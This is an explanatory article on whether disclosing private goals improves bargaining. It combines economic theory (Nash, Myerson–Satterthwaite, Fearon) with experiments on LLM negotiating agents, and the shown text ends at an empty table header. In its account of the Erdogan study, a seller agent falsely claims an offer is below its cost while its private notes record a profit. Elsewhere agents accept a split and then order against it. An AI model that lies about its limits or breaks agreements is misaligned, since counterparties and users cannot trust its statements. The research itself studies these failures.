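# Does disclosing private goals fix coordination? Information asymmetry and full transparency in multi-agent bargaining

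## What does it mean to disclose private goals in a negotiation?

Private information in a negotiation is anything relevant to the deal, such as a goal, a value or a cost, that one party knows and another does not. Economists call this an information asymmetry, and have long used it to explain why people walk away from deals that would have left both sides better off. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private values can make it impossible to avoid losing some worthwhile trades. Letting every party see what the others want seems an obvious remedy.

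Disclosure has become a practical matter since people began to hand negotiations to AI agents, programs built on language models that write messages and make decisions for a user. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic let about seventy people delegate a week of buying and selling to its Claude models. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents closed 186 deals worth more than $4,000. An agent in such a market needs its user's limits to negotiate at all. If a buyer would pay up to $1,000 if pressed, the buyer's agent can use that figure to decide when to walk away, but a seller's agent that obtains it can push the price toward $1,000.

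### A small sale

Suppose a seller would accept no less than 40 for her desk, and a buyer would pay no more than 100. These are their reservation prices, the worst prices they would accept rather than walk away. At a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 40 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*, so together they gain 60 whatever the price. This total gain from reaching an agreement is called the surplus. The price only determines how they split it, so if price is the only issue, they can lose any of it only by failing to trade.

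The buyer and seller can also negotiate the delivery date. The figures above assume that the desk arrives next month. Delivery this week costs the seller an extra 10 because she has to hire a van. It is worth an extra 30 to the buyer, who has nowhere to work. A sale with early delivery therefore creates a surplus of 130 − 50 = 80.

| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Joint payoff | Efficiency | Product of gains |
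|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Late delivery at 70 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 75% | 900 |
| Early delivery at 120 | 70 | 10 | 80 | 100% | 700 |
| Early delivery at 90 | 40 | 40 | 80 | 100% | 1,600 |

The joint optimum is the feasible outcome with the highest sum of payoffs, however the parties divide that sum. In this example, it is early delivery at any price both will accept. Efficiency is the joint payoff achieved as a share of the payoff at the joint optimum. Some experiments also report an optimum rate, the share of rounds in which the agents reach the joint optimum. A pair that always settled for late delivery would score 75% on efficiency but zero on the optimum rate.

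When a negotiation covers two issues, such as price and delivery date, the parties can trade concessions. Suppose they have provisionally agreed on late delivery at a price of 70. Early delivery would cost the seller an extra 10 and is worth an extra 30 to the buyer, so early delivery at any price between 80 and 100 would leave both better off. Neither can work this out alone, because each knows only their own figure.

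Finding out that early delivery pays is what Erdogan and colleagues call value discovery. Raising the price of an early delivery from 90 to 120 is value capture, which creates nothing and moves 30 from the buyer to the seller. A single disclosure can lead to both. If the buyer reveals that speed is worth 30 to him, the seller learns that the van is worth hiring and roughly how much she can charge for it.

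The usual benchmark for the division comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), in which the mathematician John Nash asked what two fully rational bargainers of equal skill would agree on. He required that no available agreement be better for both than the one chosen, that parties in symmetrical positions gain equally, and that removing rejected options leave the choice unchanged. The rule that satisfies these conditions, called the Nash bargaining solution, is to pick the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over no agreement. For the desk with late delivery, the product is (*p* − 40)(100 − *p*), which peaks at a price of 70, halfway between the reservation prices. With early delivery, it peaks at 90. In general, when money can change hands freely, the parties choose the agreement with the largest total gain in money and split that gain equally.

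Without money, the Nash solution and the joint optimum can differ. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter a book, a ball, a pen and other small goods, and the solution gives them gains of 12 and 5, a product of 60. If Bill had kept his ball, the gains would have been 14 and 4, which lowers the product to 56 but raises the total from 17 to 18. Adding the gains assumes that both men's utilities are measured in the same points, whereas Nash treated their scales as arbitrary.

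Experimenters turn the product into a score. For a sale where only the price *p* is negotiated, with cost *c* and value *v*, Erdogan and colleagues compute 4(*v* − *p*)(*p* − *c*)/(*v* − *c*)², which is 1 for an equal split, and they assign 0 if there is no deal. The desk with late delivery scores 1 at a price of 70 and about 0.31 at 95. An average of these scores doesn't distinguish missed deals from lopsided ones, so experimenters also need to report the agreement rate.

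Nash also assumed that each bargainer has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other", so his theory describes bargaining after disclosure. He took it as a premise that informed parties would reach an efficient agreement. He thought this premise reasonable for rational people but offered no evidence for it.

### Three problems under one name

Real negotiators mostly exchange cheap talk, which Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable messages". A seller who writes that the desk cost her 65 is sending such a message. Farrell and Rabin separate talk about private information (what the desk cost) from talk about intentions (when the van will come). The distinction is useful because people use "coordination failure" for at least three different problems, only some of which involve private information.

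The parties may not know which joint plan is best. They settle on late delivery at 70, and both are content, because neither knows the other's payoffs. Disclosure should help here, since it supplies that missing information. But knowing everyone's payoffs does not always tell the parties which plan to choose. Farrell and Rabin describe two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, who want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants. Neither has hidden preferences, but they can still go to different restaurants. They need a remark such as "I'm off to Eatery 2". Susan has no reason to say this unless it is true, and once Roberto believes her, she will want to go there.

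The parties may also agree on the best plan but disagree over who gets what. Suppose both see that early delivery is right and the price can lie anywhere from 50 to 130, but the seller holds out for 125 while the buyer offers 55. The textbook version is a couple who would rather spend the evening together than apart, though one prefers the opera and the other a prize fight. If each announces a favourite, they still haven't settled where to go. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, showed that in games with such payoffs cheap talk can bring about partial coordination, but not complete coordination if there is even a small amount of conflict. He included bargaining under complete information among the cases his analysis covers. Disclosure could make agreement easier or harder here. A seller whose cost is known can no longer pretend that it is 90, which removes one kind of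 bluff. But the price can still lie anywhere from 50 to 130, and each side now knows exactly how much the other could be made to give up.

Finally, the parties may agree on a plan and fail to carry it out. The seller accepts 90 for the desk, promises to deliver it this week, and sends it next month to save the cost of the van. In Farrell and Rabin's example, two partners in a joint enterprise earn 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if both slack, but a partner who slacks while the other works gets 8. A promise to work hard is worthless in that game, because the speaker does better by breaking it whatever the listener does. Parties can also fail to keep an agreement when they have nothing to gain by breaking it, because they forget it or get confused. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (Yao, Zou and Hawkins, 2026) had pairs of AI agents buy from a shared pool of resources for their private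 projects. Some agents proposed a split, saw their partner accept it, and then worked out their purchases afresh without referring to it. Knowing the other side's goals does little to prevent any of these failures. At most, it gives a warning. A buyer who knows that early delivery costs the seller 10 can see that the seller is tempted to delay, and withhold payment until the desk arrives.

With some care, researchers can tell these problems apart when they read transcripts. The rubric that Yao and colleagues gave to an AI judge has one label for agents with incompatible beliefs about the task. This label excludes ordinary conflicts in which both agents understand the situation and want the same scarce thing. Another label covers an agent that departs from a public commitment without warning. Researchers can't make these distinctions from an efficiency figure alone. A pair with 75% efficiency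 might have overlooked early delivery every time, or might have found it every time but argued and reached no deal in one sale out of four.

### What the parties learn, and what they know about each other's knowledge

In the desk sale, the seller does not know the buyer's limit of 100, and the buyer does not know the seller's limit of 40. If the buyer comes across the seller's accounts and learns the 40, only the seller remains uninformed. Disclosure by one party alone therefore replaces one asymmetry with another, rather than taking the pair halfway to complete information. The informed party can then aim its offers at the other's limit.

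A fact that both parties know may still not be common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* illustrates the difference with a class in which every student has heard that the instructor will be late, but each may think that nobody else has. Once a student says it aloud, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose that a broker secretly gives a seller and a buyer each other's reservation prices. The seller, thinking that hers is still secret, may falsely claim that it is 80 and expect the buyer to believe her, but the buyer will know she is lying. If the broker had read both prices aloud to them together, the claim would have been pointless. Economists say that the parties have complete information when every party's options and payoffs are common knowledge.

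Experiments with AI agents differ in whether each agent knows what the others have been told, sometimes within one study. In their auctions, Erdogan and colleagues told agents in the full-disclosure prompt that "everyone also sees" the exact values and costs. In their two-party bargaining experiment, they gave agents the seller's cost and the buyer's value but did not tell them whether the other agent had the same numbers. When only one agent received the numbers, the other did not know that it had.

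The kind of goal a party discloses also matters. The buyer can reveal a need ("I have to have the desk this week") or a payoff ("having it this week is worth 30 to me"). Knowing the need is enough for the seller to propose early delivery, but she has to know the payoff to tell that the van is worth its cost and how much to ask. Yao and colleagues revealed both agents' project specifications in their main test and, in a small variant of 12 games, each agent's reward function as well. They describe the difference as one between knowing an opponent's resource needs and knowing its incentives. Coarse disclosure reveals only part of the private information, such as a ranking of preferences. Erdogan and colleagues gave some of their bargainers another form of it, a verifier's assurance that a mutually profitable price exists.

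### Full transparency as a test

If hidden goals cause negotiations to fail, revealing those goals should prevent the failures. To test this with a full-transparency intervention, the experimenter tells each agent the others' goals before they talk and keeps the game, agents and instructions the same, so any change in the results is due to the disclosure. Suppose pairs in a long series of desk sales reach 75% efficiency with private goals and 90% with disclosed ones. The information asymmetry then accounts for 15 of the 25 percentage points of lost efficiency, and the other 10 have some other cause.

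Two more comparisons help narrow down that other source. Yao and colleagues first had each model solve the allocation problems alone with full information, and kept only the problems that every model solved on the first attempt. If a pair fails on one of these problems, the cause is not that its members couldn't do the arithmetic. They also had pairs play without exchanging messages, to measure how much talk contributes. Erdogan and colleagues also use controlled comparisons, but with smaller changes between conditions. They put an information card in each agent's prompt and change only that card.

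An improvement from disclosure is easier to interpret than no change, which could mean either that the asymmetry never mattered or that the agents had already removed it by talking. In the main experiment of Yao and colleagues, where goals were private, agents volunteered concrete details of their projects in 55.7% of rounds by the AI judge's count. Agents with full transparency still volunteered project details in 61.3% of rounds, so disclosure did not simply replace that talk. Yao and colleagues suggest that a model may rely more on facts in its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before the game, than on the same facts in a partner's message. If so, part of the measured effect comes from the authority of the system prompt.

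The cause of the shortfall that remains after disclosure is also unclear. Yao and colleagues told each agent to maximise its own reward, then measured the pair against the joint optimum. An agent that spoils the best joint plan by holding out for a larger share may therefore be following its instructions. The researchers acknowledge this and leave separating genuine misunderstanding from rational defection to future work. Intentions also stay private under "full" transparency, because an agent that can read its partner's goals still has to guess how the partner will act on them.

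The largest limit of these experiments is that the experimenter does the disclosing, so the information is true and agents have little reason to doubt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Common Knowledge* point out that a public announcement creates common knowledge, rather than just common belief, only if the announcer is telling the truth. A negotiator who discloses voluntarily can distort the truth, and an honest one may not be believed. In one negotiation that Erdogan and colleagues reproduce, a seller with a cost of 22.4 turned down an offer of 25 as "below my cost", although its private notes recorded a profit of 2.6. The buyer, who valued the item at 26.6, inferred that the cost was probably somewhat above 25 and made a last offer of 26. The seller refused again, and they lost a trade with a surplus of 4.2. An information card from the experimenter would have corrected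 the buyer's belief about the cost, but if a rule had only invited the seller to state its cost, the seller might have made the same false claim.

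## Why can hidden goals make bargaining fail?

The seller that rejected 25 as "below my cost" lost a sale by bluffing, but such a bluff is often good strategy because a buyer who has to guess the seller's cost may believe it and raise his offer. The buyer can bluff for the same reason, and when both sides do, some profitable deals fail. In the early 1980s, economists worked out the minimum loss this causes.

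### The split-the-difference game

Chatterjee and Samuelson (1983), in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information*, analysed a simple sale. The buyer and the seller each write down a price without seeing the other's. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, the good is sold at the average of the two. Otherwise there is no sale. Suppose the buyer's value *v* and the seller's cost *c* are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Both parties know this, but each knows only their own number.

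If both wrote down their true numbers, they would trade whenever the buyer's value *v* exceeded the seller's cost *c*, which happens half the time. Their joint gain would average 1/6 over all pairs, including those that shouldn't trade. But a buyer who expects the seller to be honest does best by bidding only two-thirds of his value. The low bid loses him some trades but lowers the price of the rest. The seller has a similar reason to ask for more than her cost.

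Chatterjee and Samuelson looked for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither party can improve on alone. In the one they found for this case, the buyer bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12 and the seller asks 2*c*/3 + 1/4. To see why the buyer stops there, take the seller's strategy as given. Her asking prices then lie evenly between 1/4 and 11/12. If the buyer raises his bid *b* slightly, he wins a few more sales, each worth *v* − *b* to him. He also pays half of the increase on every sale he would have made anyway, and the number of those is proportional to *b* − 1/4. He should therefore raise his bid until *v* − *b* equals (*b* − 1/4)/2, which gives *b* = 2*v*/3 + 1/12. (For values under 1/4 the formula gives a bid above *v*, but this does no harm because no seller asks so little.)

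The bid reaches the asking price only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4.

| Buyer's value | Seller's cost | Surplus | Bid | Asking price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.45 | Sale at 0.57 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.52 | Sale at 0.53 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.52 | No sale |

The average joint gain falls from 1/6 to 9/64, about 84% of what was possible. The parties miss 7 in 16 worthwhile deals but lose only about 16% of the possible gain, because the deals they miss are the ones with the least to gain. Counting agreements would therefore make the problem look much bigger than measuring efficiency would.

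Neither party in the last row is spiteful or mistaken. The buyer, who values the good at 0.60, has a 35% chance of a deal if he bids 0.48. Bidding his full 0.60 would raise the chance to 52.5% but cut his expected gain by a quarter, because he would pay more in each deal. Even if he knows that shading destroys deals and that the seller is shading too, he would lose by being the only one to stop.

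### Why better rules cannot solve the problem

Perhaps some other procedure, with more rounds or a clever broker, would remove the reason to shade. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no procedure can meet four requirements at once:

- Efficiency: the good changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does, and never otherwise.
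- Incentive compatibility: each party does best by reporting their true value or cost, if they expect the other to be honest.
- Voluntary participation: each party, knowing their own number, expects to do at least as well as by staying away.
- No outside subsidy: the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays.

The theorem concerns a single buyer and seller who are indifferent to risk and whose private values for the good are independent. Each value can fall anywhere in a known range, and the two ranges overlap, so the parties can't rule out that the good is worth more to the seller.

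Despite the second requirement, Myerson and Satterthwaite's result also covers bargaining in which people don't report their numbers honestly. This follows from what economists call the revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, however long, a broker could ask each party in confidence for their number, work out how they would have played, and impose the result. If a party could gain by lying to the broker, they could also have gained in the original game by playing as though they had a different number, so the original game wouldn't have been in equilibrium. Any equilibrium outcome of strategic haggling is therefore also the outcome of some honest procedure, and it is enough to show that no honest procedure meets the other three requirements.

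The proof adds up the gains needed to make honesty worthwhile. A buyer whose value is 0.8 could claim that it is 0.7. Whenever this claim got him the good, he would gain 0.1 more than a buyer whose value really was 0.7. To keep him honest, the rules must give him at least the same expected advantage when he reports 0.8. Applying this argument to every small step in value shows that a buyer's expected gain must rise with his value at a rate equal to his chance of getting the good.

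If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are both uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, an efficient procedure gives the good to a buyer of value *v* with probability *v*, the chance that the cost is lower. His expected gain must therefore be at least *v*²/2, which averages 1/6 over all buyers. A seller with cost *c* must likewise expect at least (1 − *c*)²/2, which also averages 1/6. Together they need an average of 1/3, but efficient trade creates only 1/6, so an outsider would have to contribute the other 1/6.

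For other distributions, let *F*(*t*) be the chance that the cost is below *t* and *G*(*t*) the chance that the value is below *t*. The smallest sufficient subsidy is the integral of *F*(*t*)(1 − *G*(*t*)) from the lowest possible value to the highest possible cost. This subsidy is positive whenever the ranges of cost and value overlap.

A broker with money to spend could achieve efficiency by charging the buyer the seller's reported cost and paying the seller the buyer's reported value. Each party's report would then affect whether they trade but not the price they face, so they would have no reason to distort it. In the desk sale with late delivery, the buyer would pay 40, the seller would receive 100, and the broker would put in 60, equal to the entire surplus. A broker who wanted to make a profit would instead restrict trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in the uniform case, the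 most profitable policy allows a sale only if *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/2, which cuts the average joint gain to half of what is possible.

Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure in the uniform case produces a sale exactly when *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4. The split-the-difference game already does this, so self-interested parties who are free to walk away can capture at most 84% of the possible gains, however they bargain. This loss is modest. Even a take-it-or-leave-it price of 1/2, with no negotiation, captures 75%. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) proves a more general bound. If the median cost is below the median value, parties with private information can still capture at least half of the gains available under full information.

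### When the theorem does not apply

The most important exception is when both sides already know that a profitable deal exists. If everyone knows that the desk costs the seller at most 60 and is worth at least 65 to the buyer, they can trade at 62 every time. The exact cost and value stay private, and neither party can change the price by misreporting them. The obstacle to efficiency is therefore doubt about whether to trade at all. The parties may still quarrel over the price, as people with complete information sometimes do, but their ignorance no longer makes failure unavoidable.

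It also matters that the bargainers know a price both can accept. In the experiments by Erdogan and colleagues, the verifier's assurance did not include one, so each bargainer could still try to gain by misrepresenting their limit.

The theorem can also fail when the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each limited to a few possible numbers. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the cost is either 1 or 4 and the value is either 0 or 3, with equal chances. The parties should trade only when the cost is 1 and the value is 3, and the rule "sell at 2 if both are willing" achieves this. But if every number in between also has some probability, however small, full efficiency becomes impossible again.

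Dropping the requirement that participation be voluntary also helps. Myerson and Satterthwaite credit d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet with a procedure that is efficient, elicits honest reports and needs no subsidy, but some people would expect to lose by taking part. It might suit an organisation that can require its own departments to take part, but not strangers in a market.

The theorem also assumes that a person's gain is the value of the good minus the price, regardless of how much money they have left. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, instead suppose that people want the good more as they get richer. They show that efficient trade is then possible if private information does not affect preferences too strongly. The paper also reviews earlier work in which the inefficiency disappears as the number of buyers and sellers grows. The problem is therefore worst for two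 parties who can trade only with each other.

### Fearon on why states fail to settle

Political scientists face a similar puzzle. War destroys things the two sides could have divided, so there should be a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) illustrates this with two players dividing $100. Either can start a war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each player, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30. In general, if side A wins with probability *p* and the costs of war, as shares of the prize, are *c*A and *c*B, both sides prefer any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B.

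Private information can hide this range. Suppose both players are certain that they would win, one perhaps because it has a secret weapon and the other because it knows that its population will put up with a long fight. Each then values war at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much.

Yet Fearon argues that ignorance alone is a poor explanation, because the two sides could tell each other what they know. In his words, the cause "cannot be simply lack of information, but whatever it is that prevents its disclosure". He argues that disclosure fails because each side can get better terms by exaggerating its strength or its willingness to fight. A truthful warning then sounds just like a bluff, so talk may fail to prevent a war that neither side wanted. Without that incentive, private information is fairly harmless. For example, if the buyer and seller of the desk have agreed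 on a price and need only find an afternoon when both are free, they can compare calendars.

Fearon treats commitment problems, like the seller's temptation to deliver the desk late, as a separate cause of bargaining failure. A rising state might promise to treat its declining rival well, but it will have reason to break that promise once it is stronger, so the rival may prefer to fight now. He also considers disputes over things that cannot be divided, such as which prince should take the Spanish throne, but finds them less convincing as a basic cause because states can usually compensate each other or link one issue to another.

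Fearon follows the game theorist John Harsanyi in holding that fully rational parties with the same information should reach the same estimate of who would win. Real governments may have the same evidence and still disagree because the question is hard, which Fearon classes as bounded rationality. Revealing secrets would not resolve such disagreements, although an observer could easily mistake them for the effects of private information.

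### How much do bargainers lose in practice?

People tend to bargain more efficiently than theory allows when they can talk first. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games*, Valley, Thompson and colleagues (2002) ran a split-the-difference auction with private values and costs, and let participants communicate before submitting offers. The pairs exceeded the efficiency of the best equilibrium, most of all when they talked face to face. In a companion experiment, McGinn, Thompson and Bazerman compared face-to-face talk, written messages and no communication.

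Valley and colleagues attribute the improvement to "dyadic" strategies, in which the two parties coordinate on one price that reflects both of their valuations. A buyer with a value of 0.60 and a seller with a cost of 0.40 might both write down 0.50 and make a sale that they would miss if they played the equilibrium strategies. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite, whose ceiling covers every game with talk beforehand as long as the parties care only about their own gains and play their best responses. People who beat the ceiling must be violating at least one of these assumptions, for instance by telling the truth when lying would have earned them more.

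Messages also seem to help in real markets. On May 23, 2016, eBay's German site began letting desktop users, but not mobile app users, attach a message to a price offer. *Communication and Bargaining Breakdown*, by Backus, Blake and colleagues, compares the two groups before and after the change. It estimates that messages reduced the rate of failed negotiations by 14% among those who sent them because of the change. The benefit took time to appear, and the pattern suggests that repeat users were learning what to write.

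The fullest measurement of the loss comes from American used-car auctions. Larsen (2020), in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining*, analysed about 265,000 attempts to sell a car at six wholesale auction houses between 2007 and 2010. The seller sets a secret minimum price, and dealers bid. If the highest bid falls short of the minimum, the top bidder and the seller can bargain, usually by phone through the auction house. Larsen used the auction prices to estimate how much buyers valued the cars, and sellers' responses to the top bid to estimate how much sellers valued them. A seller who accepts $6,000, for example, presumably doesn't value the car at more than that.

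About 35% of the negotiations failed, and in more than half of those the buyer valued the car more than the seller did. The missed deals cost 17–23% of the possible gains for cars sold by dealers, and 12–20% for those sold by banks, rental companies and other large institutions.

Larsen then calculated how well the parties could have done under the best rules possible with private information. Those rules would have fallen short of full efficiency by only about $9–59. Actual bargaining fell short of that result by $377–1,123 for dealers' cars and $223–834 for institutions' cars. The constraint Myerson and Satterthwaite identified therefore explains very little of the loss, partly because the deals it rules out would have created little surplus.

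Disclosure might recover more than $9–59, because that figure covers only the loss that private information must cause even under ideal rules, and ordinary haggling can add to it. When neither side knows the other's limit, every offer is also a signal, and the parties can fall into many different patterns of signalling, some of them very wasteful. Larsen gives this as one possible reason for the larger gap. Alternating offers may also be inefficient in themselves, or the ideal rules may be too complicated to use. The estimates do not separate these explanations. The lack of direct contact may matter too, given how much Valley and colleagues' participants gained from talking in person.

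### The same hidden values, different losses

If private information alone determined the size of the loss, different bargainers in the same position would lose about the same amount. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, tested people, language models and purpose-built programs on identical games. Each game had three players, who each started with ten chips of each colour. A green chip was worth $0.50 to everyone. For every other colour, each player had a private value between $0.10 and $1.00. If one player valued blue chips at $0.20 and another at $0.90, both could gain if the first gave the second blue chips in exchange for green ones.

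The players took turns proposing to swap one colour for another, and the other two accepted or refused. Each player made three proposals. They could not send messages, so they learned about each other's values only from offers and responses. The 216 human participants played 144 games in groups of three and were paid their gains from one of their two games in cash. Qian and colleagues then replayed the games with groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents and groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent tracks the values the others might have and rules out any that conflict with their responses. It then proposes the trade with the best combination of profit for itself and likely acceptance.

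The benchmark is the largest total gain an informed planner could achieve without leaving any player worse off. The table shows the average share of that gain each kind of group achieved.

| Players | Two colours | Three colours | Four colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 59% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 62% | 54% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42% | 42% | 37% |
| Bayesian agents | 74% | 80% | 73% |

With three colours, the Gemini groups lost 58% of the possible gain and the Bayesian groups lost 20%, although both began with the same chips and private values. Much of the Gemini groups' loss must therefore come from how they bargained. Both language models date from May 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current agents, but the comparison still shows that strategy can greatly affect losses when the information asymmetry stays the same.

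People and GPT-4o reached similar totals in different ways. People usually proposed swapping equal numbers of chips, and often refused profitable trades without finding a better one later. GPT-4o made concessions, giving an average of about 1.8 chips for each one it received in its accepted three-colour trades. It gained $0.44 from each of these trades, compared with $1.21 for people and $3.17 for the Bayesian agents. The other GPT-4o players readily accepted such offers, but agents that committed their chips early sometimes had too few left for a better trade.

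The Bayesian agents demanded the most, and the others often rejected their offers. The Bayesian agents probably still reached a high total partly because they accept any profitable offer instead of holding out for a better one. They may ask for too much when they propose, but their willingness to accept removes one of the two sources of shading in the split-the-difference game. The 80% is therefore not a fair estimate of what fully strategic players would achieve.

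The remaining 20% may not all be due to private values either. With only nine proposals, each limited to a swap between two colours, even players who knew everything about each other might not have reached the planner's total. Qian and colleagues did not run a full-transparency version, so we don't know how much of the 20% came from private values and how much from the limits on trading.

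## What happened when two AI agents were shown each other's goals?

In Yao and colleagues' game, two language-model agents buy from a shared stock of resources. Unlike Qian and colleagues, they ran a full-transparency version, where both agents could see each other's goals. The agents clashed less often and earned more together in this version, but they did not find the best joint plan any more often.

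### The game

In a typical game, the stock holds 10 units of wood, 10 of stone and 6 of gold, at prices of 1, 1.5 and 3. Each agent can spend 18 per round on at most two of the three resources. It scores by completing private projects, such as turning three units of stone into 9 points, and can repeat a project as long as its materials last. Unspent money and leftover materials are worth nothing. If the agents' combined orders for any resource exceed the stock, which Yao and colleagues call an overdraw, the round is void and both agents score zero.

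Before ordering, each agent can send up to five non-binding messages. Each agent also keeps private notes. After each round, it learns what its partner bought but not what its partner earned. A game lasts four rounds, and each agent tries to maximise its own total reward across them.

The researchers vary how much the agents' goals conflict. They measure this with a compatibility ratio, *M*/*C*, where *M* is the most the two agents can earn together and *C* is the sum of what each could earn if it had the whole stock to itself. At a ratio of 1, both agents can get their best outcome at the same time. At 0.5, the two together can earn only as much as either could alone.

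Even fully compatible agents have to agree on a plan. In one scenario with a ratio of 1, the first agent earns 2 points for each unit of stone, and the second earns 4 points for every 2 units of wood. If one buys all the stone and the other all the wood, each earns 20 points, the most it could earn alone. But the second agent could also earn 20 points from another project by buying 6 units of stone and 2 of gold. If it tries this while the first agent orders all the stone, both get nothing.

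The main experiment used ratios of about 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Agents either kept the same partner or met one whose memory had been wiped before each round, and their projects either stayed the same or changed every round, which made 12 combinations. Yao and colleagues ran ten games per combination for each pairing of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, including pairings of a model with itself, for a total of 720 games, or 2,880 rounds.

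### What the agents achieved with private goals

Pairs of the same model did much better when they could exchange messages than when they had to order without communicating, as the table shows.

| Compatibility ratio | Efficiency without talk | Efficiency with talk | Overdraws without talk | Overdraws with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.0% | 63.2% | 78.2% | 30.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 67.0% | 18.8% |
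| 1.0 | 56.8% | 87.2% | 38.5% | 8.8% |

Talking let the agents learn each other's projects and agree on who would buy what, which silent agents could not do. Measuring how much each ability contributed would require games between silent agents that already knew each other's projects, and Yao and colleagues report none.

Pairs that talked still fell well short of the joint optimum, although every model had solved every scenario alone. This solo test, which Yao and colleagues call the oracle baseline, is weaker than it looks because a model had to succeed only once on each scenario, so one that often makes mistakes could still have passed. The model was also looking for the best joint plan in the solo test, whereas an agent in the game is trying to maximise its own reward.

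In 81.7% of games, the pairs reached the joint optimum at least once in the four rounds, so they had some ability to coordinate. Yao and colleagues attribute the rounds that missed it mainly to four habits or handicaps.

In 12.5% of rounds, both agents ordered the same quantity of a shared resource, and nearly half of those rounds missed the joint optimum. The researchers call this equal split "perfunctory fairness" because the agents divide a resource evenly without checking what each could make with its half. Sonnet 4.5 split resources equally most often and appealed to fairness more than the other models did.

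Another is anchoring. In games where the projects stayed the same, pairs almost never repeated an order that had just caused an overdraw, but they were much slower to revise one that had merely scored less than it could have. Of 339 valid rounds that fell short of the optimum, 29.2% repeated the same purchases. Agents also anchored on early proposals. Most explicit suggestions about what the partner should buy came in the first message, before either agent had said what it needed. In the first round, the partner followed about a fifth of these suggestions exactly.

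The agents also broke agreements. In 52.3% of overdrawn rounds, a keyword search found words of agreement in the last few messages. In one such round, an agent offered to take eight wood and two stone and leave its partner two wood and eight stone. The partner accepted and placed its order. The first agent then calculated that ten wood would let it run its best project twice, and ordered ten. The deal would have earned each agent 9 points, but the orders for wood totaled 12, so both scored zero. Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia" because the agent's notes at that point do not mention the split it had proposed.

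Wiping one partner's memory between rounds lowered the optimum rate by 6.3 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 7.7 for Qwen 3.5 Flash, but raised it slightly for Sonnet 4.5. Keeping memory could also lead pairs to repeat a bad plan. When goals were fully compatible, Qwen pairs with continuous memory repeated an order they could have improved in 31 of 51 cases, compared with 5 of 24 when one partner's memory was wiped.

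### What disclosure changed

In the full-transparency intervention, Yao and colleagues put both agents' project specifications in each agent's system prompt. They ran 120 games between Qwen 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini and compared them with the 120 games the same two models played in the main experiment.

The paper describes this pair as the weakest mixed pairing when goals conflict, at 74.0% efficiency, but its results put Qwen 3.5 Flash with Sonnet 4.5 lower, at 63.8%. The full-transparency test therefore used the middle pair of three by efficiency, and the pair with the most to gain was not tested.

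| Measure | Private goals | Disclosed goals |
|---|---|---|
| Overdraw rate | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Efficiency | 79.6% | 85.3% |
| Optimum rate | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Perfunctory equal splits | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Misaligned mental models | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Anchoring on an improvable plan | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Abandoned agreements | 14.8% | 13.8% |

The two agents lost 20.4% of the possible joint payoff when their goals were private and 14.7% when they were shown each other's goals. By this measure, hidden goals account for a little over a quarter of the loss under private goals.

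The gain from disclosure came from fewer annulled rounds and better results in rounds that were valid but not optimal. Calculated from the rates, annulled rounds fell from 59 to 39 out of 480 in each condition. Rounds at the joint optimum also fell, from 254 to 240, while valid but suboptimal rounds rose from 167 to 201. If efficiency is a simple average over rounds, these suboptimal rounds earned about 77% of the optimum with private goals and about 84% with disclosed ones.

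Optimal rounds fell from 254 to 240, but two samples of 480 rounds could easily differ by that much by chance, especially as the four rounds of a game influence one another. The fall is therefore no evidence that disclosure did harm. The fall in overdraws is somewhat harder to attribute to chance, but it too comes from a single pair of models.

The largest change was the near disappearance of what the AI judge labelled misaligned mental models, meaning incompatible beliefs about the task. Some of these misunderstandings probably arose because both agents have a "project_a", a "project_b" and a "project_c", but each name refers to different projects on the two lists. In one game with private goals, an agent insisted that project_c required two stone, and its partner replied, "My project c needs gold×5, not stone", though each was right about its own list. In another, an agent disclosed its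 projects accurately and its partner asked which rule set it was using. The prompt says that the other party has different projects, but agents often seem to have missed the implication. Giving the projects different names might have prevented some of these disputes without disclosing anything.

Agents abandoned agreements almost as often as when their goals were private. This is roughly what one would expect if their problem is sticking to a plan, since knowing a partner's goals does not make an agent more likely to keep its own promise.

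The effect of disclosure also depended on how far the goals conflicted.

| Compatibility ratio | Efficiency, private | Efficiency, disclosed | Optimum rate, private | Optimum rate, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
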